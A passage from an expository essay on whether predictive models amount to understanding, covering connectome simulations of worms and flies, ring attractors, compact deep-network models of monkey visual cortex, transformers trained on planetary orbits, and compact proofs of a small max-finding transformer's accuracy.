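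Randi and colleagues also used the measured responses to predict correlations in the neurons' spontaneous activity. Synapse counts alone predicted these correlations poorly, the simulation based on anatomy did somewhat better, and a simulation based on the measured responses did best. The best version of that simulation drove six neurons chosen because they gave the closest match, so its score is partly the result of that choice. The researchers chose the driven neurons for the anatomical simulation in the same way, though, and it worked best with all neurons driven.

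The atlas is a table of the effects of interventions. It lists what happens when RID fires, for example, but looking up a measured effect is different from predicting one. The table doesn't cover what happens when two neurons fire together, which Randi and colleagues leave to future experiments. The engineered worms also crawled at only about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their neurons may respond somewhat differently.

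Other researchers can use the atlas to test explanations. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates simulated neurons one at a time and compares the resulting map with the measured one. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped the worm's neuropeptide signalling in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, which adds a second network to the synaptic one.

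### A fly's brain and its cell types

The connectome of an adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, is far larger than the worm's. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the FlyWire map of one female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Software traced the neurons through the electron-microscope images, and research groups, paid teams and volunteers corrected its mistakes.

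Even a bare list of which neurons connect is long. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives 2,701,601 connections after dropping the weak ones. Specifying which of the roughly 19.4 billion ordered pairs of neurons are connected takes about 38 million bits if one exploits no regularities. The code of the whole-cell model of *M. genitalium* was a similar length, at about 48 million bits.

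Biologists shorten the list by sorting neurons into types. The fly's compound eye has about 800 facets, each with its own set of light-sensing cells. These cells connect to about 800 neurons of a type called L1, which connect to about 800 of a type called Mi1. Two rules replace thousands of connections. In *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, Matsliah, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended this to the whole right optic lobe, the part of the brain behind the eye. They call its wiring diagram too complex to comprehend or even visualise, and they sorted its roughly 38,500 internal neurons into 227 types, an average of about 170 neurons per type. This reduces a table of connections from about 1.5 billion entries between neurons to 51,529 between types.

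Sorting neurons into types compresses the wiring diagram much less outside the optic lobes. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) counts 8,453 types in the whole brain. More than half of the brain's neurons are internal to the two optic lobes. The remaining 62,000 or so share over 8,000 types, an average of at most seven or eight neurons per type. Of the types that Schlegel and colleagues could match between two flies, 59 per cent contain only one neuron on each side of the brain, so sorting those neurons into types removes only the repetition between left and right.

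A type is useful as a summary only if other flies have it too. Researchers had proposed 5,235 types based on the shapes of neurons in the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another fly's central brain. Schlegel and colleagues treated each type as a prediction about the new brain. They found 56 per cent of the types easily and another 13 per cent after merging or splitting them, but could not reliably find the remaining 32 per cent. Some of these were missing because the hemibrain's borders cut neurons short. Most of the others seem to reflect peculiarities of the first fly, which researchers could identify only by comparing it with a second.

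Individual connections vary as well. A single-synapse connection between two cell types in the hemibrain has a 42 per cent chance of appearing on a given side of the FlyWire brain, whereas connections of more than ten synapses reappear over 90 per cent of the time. These stronger connections are only 16 per cent of those between types, but they contain about 79 per cent of the synapses. Schlegel and colleagues warn that reconstruction errors alone may explain a difference of up to 30 per cent in the number of synapses. A description of fruit flies in general can therefore leave out much of what a complete map of one fly contains.

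Researchers have begun to predict functions from the shortened map. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) argues from connections alone that six cell types in the fly's optic lobe help it see shapes by registering the local orientation of what is in view. He offers this as a prediction for others to test by recording from the neurons.

### A simulated visual system that learned to see motion

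Because wiring leaves so much undetermined, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined it with an assumption about what the circuit does in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They took part of the optic lobe to compute visual motion, and asked what the unknown connection strengths would have to be for its wiring to do this.

They assembled a local wiring diagram for 64 cell types from earlier reconstructions and repeated it across 721 columns, much as the facets repeat across the eye. The resulting network has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a response speed, and the synapses between any two types have the same strength. This leaves 734 adjustable numbers, compared with well over a million for a network with unknown wiring.

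Lappalainen and colleagues then trained the network on video clips, with standard neural network methods, until a small decoder could use it to estimate how each part of the image was moving. They used no recordings from flies for training. Because different settings might perform equally well, they trained 50 copies from different starting values and compared the ten best with results from 26 published studies.

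Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Biologists knew the preference of 32 of the cell types, and the median prediction of the ten copies was right for all 32. The copy that performed best at detecting motion got 30 right. Training contributed little to this accuracy, because networks with the correct wiring and signs but random values for everything else also predicted these preferences well.

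Motion was a harder test. T4 neurons respond to bright edges moving in a particular direction, and T5 neurons respond to dark edges moving in a particular direction. The trained networks correctly predicted these responses and predicted that the neurons feeding T4 and T5 have no preferred direction. Networks with random connection strengths did poorly on this test. Training alone was not enough either, because trained networks given only a list of which cell types connect also predicted neural activity poorly.

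The simulation shows how a T4 neuron can tell directions apart. The subtype T4c, which prefers upward motion, receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from a point above. Suppose, for illustration, that an edge takes 20 milliseconds to travel between the two points and that inhibition takes 20 milliseconds longer than excitation to act. An edge moving up reaches the centre first and excites the neuron. It reaches the upper point 20 milliseconds later, and the inhibition arrives 20 milliseconds after that, too late to prevent a response. An edge moving down passes the upper point 20 milliseconds before it reaches the centre, so excitation and inhibition arrive together and largely cancel. Earlier experiments had already supported this explanation, which is much shorter than a description of the network from which Lappalainen and colleagues recovered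 it.

But training alone did not identify the mechanism. The 50 copies fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The upward group, which is correct, had the lowest error, but by less than half a per cent compared with the downward group. In the downward group, two of the neurons that inhibit T4 had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A single measurement of T4c in a real fly is enough to choose the correct group, which then gives the right preferences for the other two neurons.

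These tests concern predictive power. The researchers compared the network's activity with existing recordings from intact flies, which they had not used to build the network. They did not test predictions of what silencing a neuron would do.

### Simulating a whole fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) did test such forecasts. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, they simulate 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map without any training. Every neuron obeys the same equations:

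dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has recently received. g fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and v follows it with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and each of its synapses then changes g in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts, upwards for an excitatory transmitter and downwards for an inhibitory one. By these equations, one spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together.

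The 0.275 is the only free parameter. The other constants come from earlier studies of flies, and the signs come from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from its appearance in the electron-microscope images. The neurons are all silent until the researchers activate some of them.

Shiu and colleagues first tested their simulation of the fly brain on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation made MN9 fire in every run. After the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's particular wiring.

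The largest test used light to activate 106 types of neuron in the feeding region of living flies, one type at a time. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of these made flies extend the proboscis. So did 4 of the 95 types predicted to have no effect. The simulation was therefore correct for 95 per cent of the types. Predicting no effect for every type would have been correct for 87 per cent, but it would have missed all 14 types that caused the movement, 10 of which the simulation identified.

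Silencing neurons gave similar results. The simulation predicted that flies need six particular types of neuron to respond to water, and silencing five of these made flies less likely to extend the proboscis. It also predicted that flies could do without five other types that respond to water, and four of those predictions were correct. Silencing single parts can mislead, as it did with the microprocessor. In the simulated brain, it usually had the greatest effect when the taste was weak, because a strong taste reaches MN9 by more routes and losing one matters less.

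The simulation predicted that activating taste neurons called Ir94e would reduce the firing of MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. This went against earlier work, which had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The prediction held in living flies. When the researchers activated the neurons with light, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water, but they still extended it to a solution 20 times as strong.

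Shiu and colleagues also simulated a separate circuit, which makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The simulation predicted that aBN1 would respond strongly only to the first group, and recordings from flies matched this prediction. Someone with only the wiring diagram would probably have expected both groups to activate aBN1. Three inhibitory neurons seem to block the second group in the simulation, because silencing them allowed that group to activate aBN1. Nobody had tested this in a fly when the paper appeared.

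Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent were correct. Excluding the screen of 106 neuron types, most of which had no effect, 84 per cent were correct. Some of the failures have plausible explanations. The simulation did not predict that a neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that helps to drive MN9, so Phantom may work by releasing the third neuron from inhibition. The simulated neurons are silent at rest, so there is no inhibition to release. The simulation also failed for Usnea, a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides.

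Feeding and grooming are favourable cases. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding because its sensory inputs and motor outputs are both in the map. They expect poor results for circuits that rely on neuromodulators or on signals outside synapses, and cite the worm as evidence. The success in the fly therefore doesn't contradict Randi's findings, which cover nearly all the neurons in the worm's head.

The simulation contains the whole connectome, so it isn't a short description of the brain, but it can help someone find a short description of one behaviour. Shiu and colleagues activated and silenced simulated neurons and identified 47 that respond to sugar and can make MN9 fire. They predicted that 14 of these are also necessary, at least when the taste is weak. Like Transtrum and Qiu's reductions, the list applies to only one question, and a biologist studying how flies remember sugar would need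 a different list.

### How many neurons must one record?

Lappalainen and colleagues found that a single measurement could distinguish between rival networks with the same wiring. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many measurements this takes in general. One simulated network, the teacher, represented a brain. A second, the student, had the teacher's connectome but not the teacher's neuron properties, such as how easily each neuron fires. The researchers trained the student to match recordings from a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others.

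Beiran and Litwin-Kumar simulated several networks, two of which used the wiring of real fly circuits, and tried to predict the activity of all the neurons from recordings of a few. Their predictions for the unrecorded neurons were well above chance when they used the connectome, but failed without it. The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. For instance, if the activity of a thousand neurons is always some mixture of the same three signals, it has three dimensions. Experimenters can also use the researchers' theory to choose which neurons to record first.

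This is promising for large brains if their activity is simple enough, and the fly brain's may be. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, an analysis of the wiring suggests that the brain's activity is best described by small groups of neurons that hardly affect one another. Experiments that disturb real neurons still have to test this.

In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's simulations, the connectome includes every connection, and only the properties of the neurons are unknown. But in a living worm, some neurons influence each other without any synapse, so a student network given only the wiring would have to reproduce those effects through the wrong routes.

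### The ring that keeps a heading

A short theory of how animals track their heading existed before the fly's wiring for it was mapped. In the mid-1990s, theorists studying rats proposed that a brain could track which way the animal is facing with a ring of neurons, one for each direction. Neurons for similar directions excite each other, and those for opposite directions inhibit each other. Activity then gathers in a single "bump", whose position on the ring represents the heading.

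With N neurons numbered around the ring, the bump is steady when each neuron's activity r satisfies

rᵢ = [ Σⱼ w(i − j) rⱼ + I ]₊

where I is a constant input and the bracket with a plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The connection strength depends only on i − j, the distance around the ring, for example as

w(d) = −a + b cos(2πd/N)

If a bump satisfies the first equation at one position, it does so at every other position too, because moving it leaves every distance unchanged. With suitable values of a and b, the ring can therefore hold any of its N headings without further information from the eyes. Theorists call such a network a *ring attractor* because its activity settles into one of these patterns.

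The theory includes two more sets of neurons that let the bump follow a turn. Each neuron in the first set receives a signal from one position on the ring and sends it to the next position clockwise, and the second set does the same anticlockwise. When the animal turns, one set becomes more active and moves the bump around the ring.

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a bump in flies. The neurons form an actual ring in the middle of the brain. The bump moved around this ring as the fly turned, and it persisted when the fly was in darkness. Two years later, Jayaraman's group used light to create an artificial bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump disappeared and the new one remained, as expected if the ring can hold only one heading. Electron-microscope maps later showed that the neurons active during turns have the shifted connections the theory requires. According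 to Shiu and colleagues, an earlier simulation similar to theirs also reproduced the behaviour of a ring attractor.

The theory is short because the ring's wiring repeats. A ring of 16 neurons has 256 possible connections, counting each neuron's connection to itself, but the table of their strengths has only 16 different entries because each row is the row above shifted by one place. A rule can replace the table, and for the ring that rule has only two constants, a and b. The table of addition modulo 113 has the same structure, so a rule can replace it too. The columns of the optic lobe also repeat, which let Lappalainen and colleagues describe 1.5 million connections with so few adjustable numbers. The rest of the fly's brain may be harder to compress this way because single-neuron types are common there.

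The theory also made it clear what to look for in the wiring. With only the map, a biologist would have had to notice the shifted connections among millions of others and guess what they were for. But Randi and colleagues mention the fly's compass as a circuit whose connections change with experience, and a wiring diagram from one moment can't show those changes.

### A definition of understanding without brevity

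Jain, who leads connectomics at Google, and Lichtman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, propose defining understanding by three abilities for circuits that may have no such theory. The first is to simulate a circuit's activity under varied conditions, given its wiring and the relevant properties of its neurons. The second is to predict what will happen if someone silences neurons, cuts connections or changes their strengths. The third is to generate artificial connectomes that statistical tests, and perhaps tests of function, can't distinguish from real ones.

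Judged by intervention success, Shiu and colleagues understand parts of the fly's feeding and grooming circuits fairly well. In the worm, predictions from the published wiring would fail the test of predictive power, while predictions from the responses Randi and colleagues measured would do better.

Jain and Lichtman don't include brevity among their requirements. The third, the ability to produce realistic connectomes, comes closest, because a model that can do this must have captured some of their regularities. If it also gives real connectomes a high probability, it can encode them in fewer bits. But the model might itself be a neural network with millions of weights. Jain and Lichtman think AI will be essential for discovering the rules of neural wiring, and their definition doesn't require anyone to be able to state what the model has learned. This is close to what Queloz and Beckmann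 call opaque understanding.

Lichtman had already doubted that people could understand a brain in the usual sense. Around the start of 2020, the neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts asked him for the magazine Nautilus whether a holistic understanding of the brain would ever be possible. Lichtman answered "No" and compared the brain to New York City, which nobody can say they have suddenly understood, because too much happens there at once, even though the data are available. He thought language was the wrong tool for a million simultaneous events because it presents one idea after another. He suggested that neuroscientists aim to describe the brain rather than understand it.

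Guitchounts worried that a description has to leave things out, and that choosing what to leave out already requires some understanding. This applies to connectomes too. Schlegel and colleagues could decide which differences between neurons to ignore only after comparing two brains, and the theorists who built the ring models left out nearly everything about a neuron except the direction it represents.

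The comparison with New York is persuasive for the whole brain but less so for its parts. The ring attractor explains one circuit in terms a person can grasp, and it has correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. Lichtman's doubts also do not fit well with the later definition. In the *Nautilus* interview, he imagined a machine with the same wiring as a human brain and said that we would understand it no better than we understand deep learning. If that machine worked as the brain does, it would pass the first test that he and Jain proposed in 2026, and anyone who could run it with some of its neurons silenced would pass the second.

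## Accurate prediction with and without a short account: visual cortex and planetary orbits

Jain and Lichtman's definition of understanding would accept a predictor that nobody can summarise. Neuroscientists who study vision already have such predictors. The most accurate are deep neural networks that predict how strongly a neuron in a monkey's brain will respond to a picture. These networks have millions of parameters, so a researcher who builds one may be no more able to explain it than the brain it models.

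### Shrinking a model of visual cortex

Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* that networks thousands of times smaller can predict almost as well. The researchers mainly studied V4, an area midway along the visual pathway of macaque monkeys, where neurons respond to edges, curves, textures and colours. An earlier version, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023), describes the experiments in detail. Electrodes in three monkeys recorded about 50 neurons per session while the animals looked at images, each shown for a tenth of a second. The 44 sessions used for training covered about 78,000 different images.

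The researchers first built a large model with 60 million parameters. It passes each image through part of ResNet50, a network others had trained to recognise objects, and then through a collection of smaller networks trained on the recordings. For a typical neuron, this model explained 60 per cent of the variation in responses to new images, after a correction for randomness that no model could predict. A weighted sum of ResNet50's activations explained 45 per cent.

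They then made a separate small network for each neuron. Training one directly on the recordings explained only 11 per cent of the variation, because there were too few images. So they had the large model predict responses to 12 million images and trained the small network on those predictions, a technique called *distillation*. The network detects patterns by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. They removed filters that contributed little to the output, which is called *pruning*, and retrained what was left. The typical compact model kept 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the large model, and explained 55 per cent of the variation.

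Each compact model has roughly 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer than the large model, but it models only one neuron instead of all of them. Compact models for the roughly 220 neurons in the test sessions would have about 2.6 million parameters in total, around 23 times fewer than the large model. Sharing layers among neurons reduces the number further. When Cowley and colleagues built a single network with the same first three layers for every neuron, accuracy levelled off at around 50 filters per layer.

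To test the compact models, the researchers used them to choose images for each neuron and showed those images to the monkeys in a later session. The photographs the models ranked highest out of half a million produced about 2.4 times the average response, and images synthesised to maximise a model's output produced about 2.5 times. The models had predicted that the synthetic images would do better than any photograph, so their predictions were too high for images unlike those in their training. They were more accurate for slightly altered photographs. Changes averaging 4 per cent of the brightness range raised the neurons' responses by 84 per cent or lowered them by 33 per cent, in the directions predicted.

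Cowley and colleagues call these causal tests. The tests are much harder than predicting responses to randomly chosen photographs, but the researchers changed only the image, not the brain. A model that gave the right answers but computed them differently from the neuron would also pass.

### How one compact model detects dots

The compact models are small enough to examine part by part. Their early layers contain similar filters, and the models differ mainly in how their later layers combine the filters' outputs. Cowley and colleagues traced this combining step in a model that responds strongly to a few small dots.

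Four filters in the third layer each detect one curved corner of a dot, and no filter in the network detects a whole dot. Two other third-layer filters inhibit the output when they detect a large edge. The network adds the results at each point of the image and passes on only totals above a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that each corner filter contributes 1 and the threshold is 2. The corners of a small dot are so close together that all four contributions fall on the same spot and add up to 4. The corners of a large dot contribute only 1 at each of four separate spots, and its large edges add inhibition. A tiny dot hardly excites the corner filters.

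The researchers found this mechanism partly by ablation. Removing a particular filter in the fourth layer left the model equally responsive to dots of every size. No single filter in the third layer was as important, and removing 40 of that layer's 54 filters at once had little effect on the model's size preference.

The explanation is short and probably correct for the compact model. Cowley and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis about the real neuron. Others could test this hypothesis by tracing connections and disturbing cells. They picked this model because its preference was clear, and some of the other compact models may be harder to explain. The 2026 paper reports strong compression in two more visual areas, one earlier and one later in the pathway. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* found that compressed models of human brain scans predicted responses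 in some visual areas better than the uncompressed model.

### A simulated neuron in three features

A second group, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), simplified a model of a single neuron by restricting the situation it had to respond to. In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, they began with detailed simulations of neurons in the part of a rat's brain that receives signals from its whiskers. Such a simulation has thousands of parameters for the shape of the cell and the electrical properties of its branches. The researchers asked which features of a neuron's input predict whether it will fire after something moves one whisker of an anaesthetised rat.

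Three were enough: how far each active synapse is from the cell body, how recently it was active, and how recently the neuron itself fired. The reduced model calculates

drive = Σ w(distance) × u(time since active) − penalty(time since last spike)

where the sum runs over the active synapses. Excitatory synapses count positively and inhibitory ones negatively, and each kind has its own weights w and u. The greater the drive, the more likely the neuron is to fire. Synapses more than about half a millimetre from the cell body count for almost nothing, and excitatory input matters most about 4 milliseconds after it arrives.

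The reduced models predicted whether each of seven simulated neurons would fire within 25 milliseconds. They were right in 90.9 per cent of trials on average, and in 96.7 per cent for the best neuron. These figures measure agreement with the detailed simulation, since nobody can yet record every synapse of such a neuron in a living rat. The reduced models also passed a test of intervention. When Bast and colleagues removed the whisker signals from one type of cell in a deeper layer, the simulated neurons responded to fewer whiskers, as neurons had in an earlier experiment on living rats.

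Like the reduced models of Erk, this one suits only the question its makers chose. It can't reproduce bursts of spikes, which are more common in awake animals, and Bast and colleagues expect other conditions to need their own reductions. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) needed a seven-layer neural network to model a similar simulated neuron for a rich variety of inputs.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

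In both of these cases, researchers found a short account inside an accurate model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether accurate prediction guarantees that there is one to find. They chose planetary motion because the right answer is known. Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's law explains those shapes, and it also gives the force on a planet:

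F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. The transformer's R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data. Its average squared error even 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had stayed still.

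They then *fine-tuned* the network, or trained it further on a small new data set, to take the same kind of input but output the force on the planet instead of its next position. A few examples can't determine the force for every possible orbit, so the network's output for other orbits depends on what it learned before. If it already computed something like Newton's force to predict positions, a few examples should be enough to teach it to output that force. If it predicted positions some other way, its forces for other orbits will probably be wrong. Predicting more orbits could not reveal the difference, because both kinds of network would do well.

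Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the fine-tuned network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For comparison, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the formula search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

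This comparison is not quite fair, because the simple method was given the planet's mass, while the transformer could not work it out from the orbit. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to accelerate. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the training data. The test on our solar system avoids the problem, because they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. Most of our planets have nearly circular orbits, so the correct force was close to an arrow of constant length pointing at the Sun, but the transformer still got it wrong.

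The results show that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but the five formulas don't establish that the network contains several laws of its own. Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a formula search applied to inaccurate predictions could easily return a different formula each time.

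### What a predictor can leave out

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well without learning the underlying structure. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves until almost every move the networks predicted was legal, then fine-tuned some of them to output the position on the board. These networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between positions that allow the same ones.

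Training on moves still helped. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer to identify which player had more pieces on the board, it was right 96 per cent of the time if it had first been trained to predict moves, and 75 per cent if it had not. A predictor can therefore retain much, but not all, of the structure behind its data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed. Vafa's network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this poorly, so a circular orbit became a blurred cloud in its internal representation. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

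They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's law requires only two. If Δt is the time between observations, M is the mass of the sun and **r** is the planet's position relative to it, then approximately

**r**(t + Δt) = 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − Δt² GM **r**(t)/r³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. When a network could use only two positions, Liu and colleagues could recover the force almost perfectly from its activations (R² of about 0.999). When a network could use 100 positions, they could instead recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well (R² of about 0.9). The network with the longer history seems to predict as Kepler might have done, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it.

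The network with the longer history also predicted better, because a long history averages out noise. A researcher who chose between the two networks by their accuracy on orbits would pick the one that represents the force less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for having a model of the world. Their evidence is incomplete, because they read the force from the network's activations but did not alter the represented force to see whether the predictions changed as Newton's law requires.

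### Questions that the old data leave open

Asking for forces exposed Vafa's network because nothing in its original training had required them. Another way to expose such a predictor is to change something that stayed fixed in all its data. Imagine that a sun suddenly loses half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r has a speed v given by

v² = GM/r

A planet in a circular orbit of radius r around a sun of mass M has v² = GM/r. To escape from a sun of mass M′, it needs v² to be at least 2GM′/r. If the sun's mass suddenly halved, this threshold would fall to exactly GM/r, so the planet would leave and never return. A network that fits ellipses to past positions would at first predict that the planet stays in orbit.

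Liu's two-position network should fail as well. Every sun in its training data had the same mass, and it has no input for mass, so at best it has learned the pull of a sun of that mass. In Vafa's simulations, where the suns' masses varied tenfold, two positions would not have been enough to predict the third. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would handle unfamiliar situations, but the example of the halved sun shows that this depends on which quantities are variables in the law it has learned.

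Being able to state a law does not guarantee that a model will apply it, either. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, although such models can easily recite Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better. Queloz and Beckmann treat a correct explanation as a fallible sign of understanding, and this result suggests that it may be an especially weak sign in a system trained on text that contains the explanation.

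### Is accurate prediction enough?

AI models can now predict brain activity that no theory explains. "Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?", an essay in *The Transmitter*, uses the orbit experiment to defend short theories. According to the essay, people can apply a compressed theory from one domain to another. Newton's law explains tides and falling apples as well as the motion of planets. Hubel and Wiesel discovered neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, and their work later inspired the convolutional networks used in computer vision. A network that only reproduces recordings would not give people an idea they could use in other domains.

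The essay also presents the opposing argument that the public will probably not mind that nobody understands a model if its accurate predictions lead to drugs that reach the brain, or to patterns of stimulation that suppress seizures. The United States spends over $50 billion a year on its two main science agencies and about $200 million on its arts endowment. The essay takes this as evidence that taxpayers fund science for its benefits, however beautiful scientists find their theories.

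A theory's brevity is better evidence that it will transfer when the theory compresses data from several domains. Brevity alone can't explain why Newton's law transfers so well, because Kepler's laws are also short and compress the records of planets orbiting one sun very well. Newton's law has the advantage when the data also include tides and falling apples. Petrie and colleagues' one-parameter epidemic models were similarly short but failed outside the periods they covered.

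The practical argument also has a gap, because stimulating a brain to stop a seizure is an intervention, and a network trained only on undisturbed brains has no data on what stimulation does. With enough data from stimulated brains, a network that nobody can summarise might well be good enough. Shiu and colleagues' simulation of the fly brain is not short either, but it predicted the effects of silencing neurons quite well.

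Cowley's work could serve both purposes. Samuel Diamond, writing for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, reports the hope that images chosen to drive neurons strongly might one day help rebuild synapses lost in Alzheimer's disease. The large model might be as good as the compact ones for choosing such images, but a biologist who wants to know which connections to trace needs a model she can understand. Both uses require checking the predictions in a living brain. The researchers discovered the compact models' overconfidence about synthetic images only by showing those images to the monkeys.

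## Small transformers: measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Cowley and colleagues could check their compact models only on a sample of images. If an artificial network is small enough, researchers can prove how well it performs on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how well we understand a network by how much our explanation of it shortens such a proof.

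### Two measures of a proof

Each theorem has the form "this network answers at least a fraction b of all inputs correctly." The first part of its proof is a mathematical argument, written once, that a certain calculation on a network's weights never gives a number above the network's true accuracy. The second part is a record of that calculation for one network, and the result is b. The record is far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

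Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous calculation. Stating that the accuracy is at least zero takes no calculation but is useless. To do well on both, a researcher needs true facts about the network that let her skip most of the calculation without loosening the bound much. A mistaken explanation loosens her bound but can't lead her to a false theorem, because she must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. She also can't hide facts about the network in the general argument, because that argument has to hold for any weights. Only the checking is counted, so she can take as long as she likes to find the explanation.

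Proof length, counted in operations, differs from description length. "Try every input" is a very short program, but it can take a long time to run, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Counting operations also gives a good answer to Mendel's question about ZIP files, because compressing the weights saves storage but doesn't remove any steps from the proof.

The method has limited use for interventions. The general argument holds for any weights, so someone who alters the network can repeat the calculation and get a valid lower bound on its new accuracy. But a loose bound may fall sharply even when the accuracy has hardly changed, so it guarantees a minimum accuracy without predicting the actual one.

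### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5 per cent of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. The networks' average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92 per cent.

Each network has one attention head, a component that weighs up how much each number in the sequence should contribute to the output. If t₁ to t₄ are the four numbers and q is the last of them, the score of a possible answer c is approximately

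score(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ V(tᵢ, c) + D(q, c)

and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The attention weights wᵢ add up to 1, and each is proportional to the exponential of an attention score A(q, tᵢ). Anyone can calculate the tables A, V and D from the network's weights. (The formula leaves out some small terms that depend on the order of the numbers.)

The tables show that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A hardly depends on q, and it rises by about 1.24 each time tᵢ goes up by one, so a number gets e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In nearly every row of V, the largest entry is the one where c equals tᵢ, so the head copies whatever it attends to. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which is rare. D and the order of the numbers make little difference.

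The brute-force proof uses none of this. It runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 140 trillion operations.

The proof can check fewer sequences because the head computes a weighted average. Take the sequence 10, 50, 20, 30. The 10 and the 20 both draw some attention away from the 50, but a mixture of the two can do no more harm than the worse of them alone. It is therefore enough to check sequences that contain, besides 50s and the final 30, only 10s or only 20s. Since order hardly matters, the researchers could also assume the worst order for each set of numbers without weakening the bound much. This leaves about 179,000 cases, one for each combination of a largest number, a last number, a third number and the number of times the third occurs. Calculating the tables once and reusing them also means that each case takes much less computation. The resulting bound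 is 95.3 per cent.

The next way to shorten the proof uses what the head attends to and copies. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, full attention to the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of any other. Full attention to a smaller number can typically put some wrong answer about 43 points ahead. A number just one below the largest gets about a third as much attention, which reduces that 43-point lead to about 13, and this could still outweigh the 7. For a number three below, the lead shrinks to about 1. So when the other numbers are all at least a few steps below the largest, their exact values don't matter, and the proof can treat them as one case. This leaves at most about 6,300 cases. However, the proof counts sequences with a close runner-up, about 7 per cent of the total, as errors even though the network gets most of them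 right.

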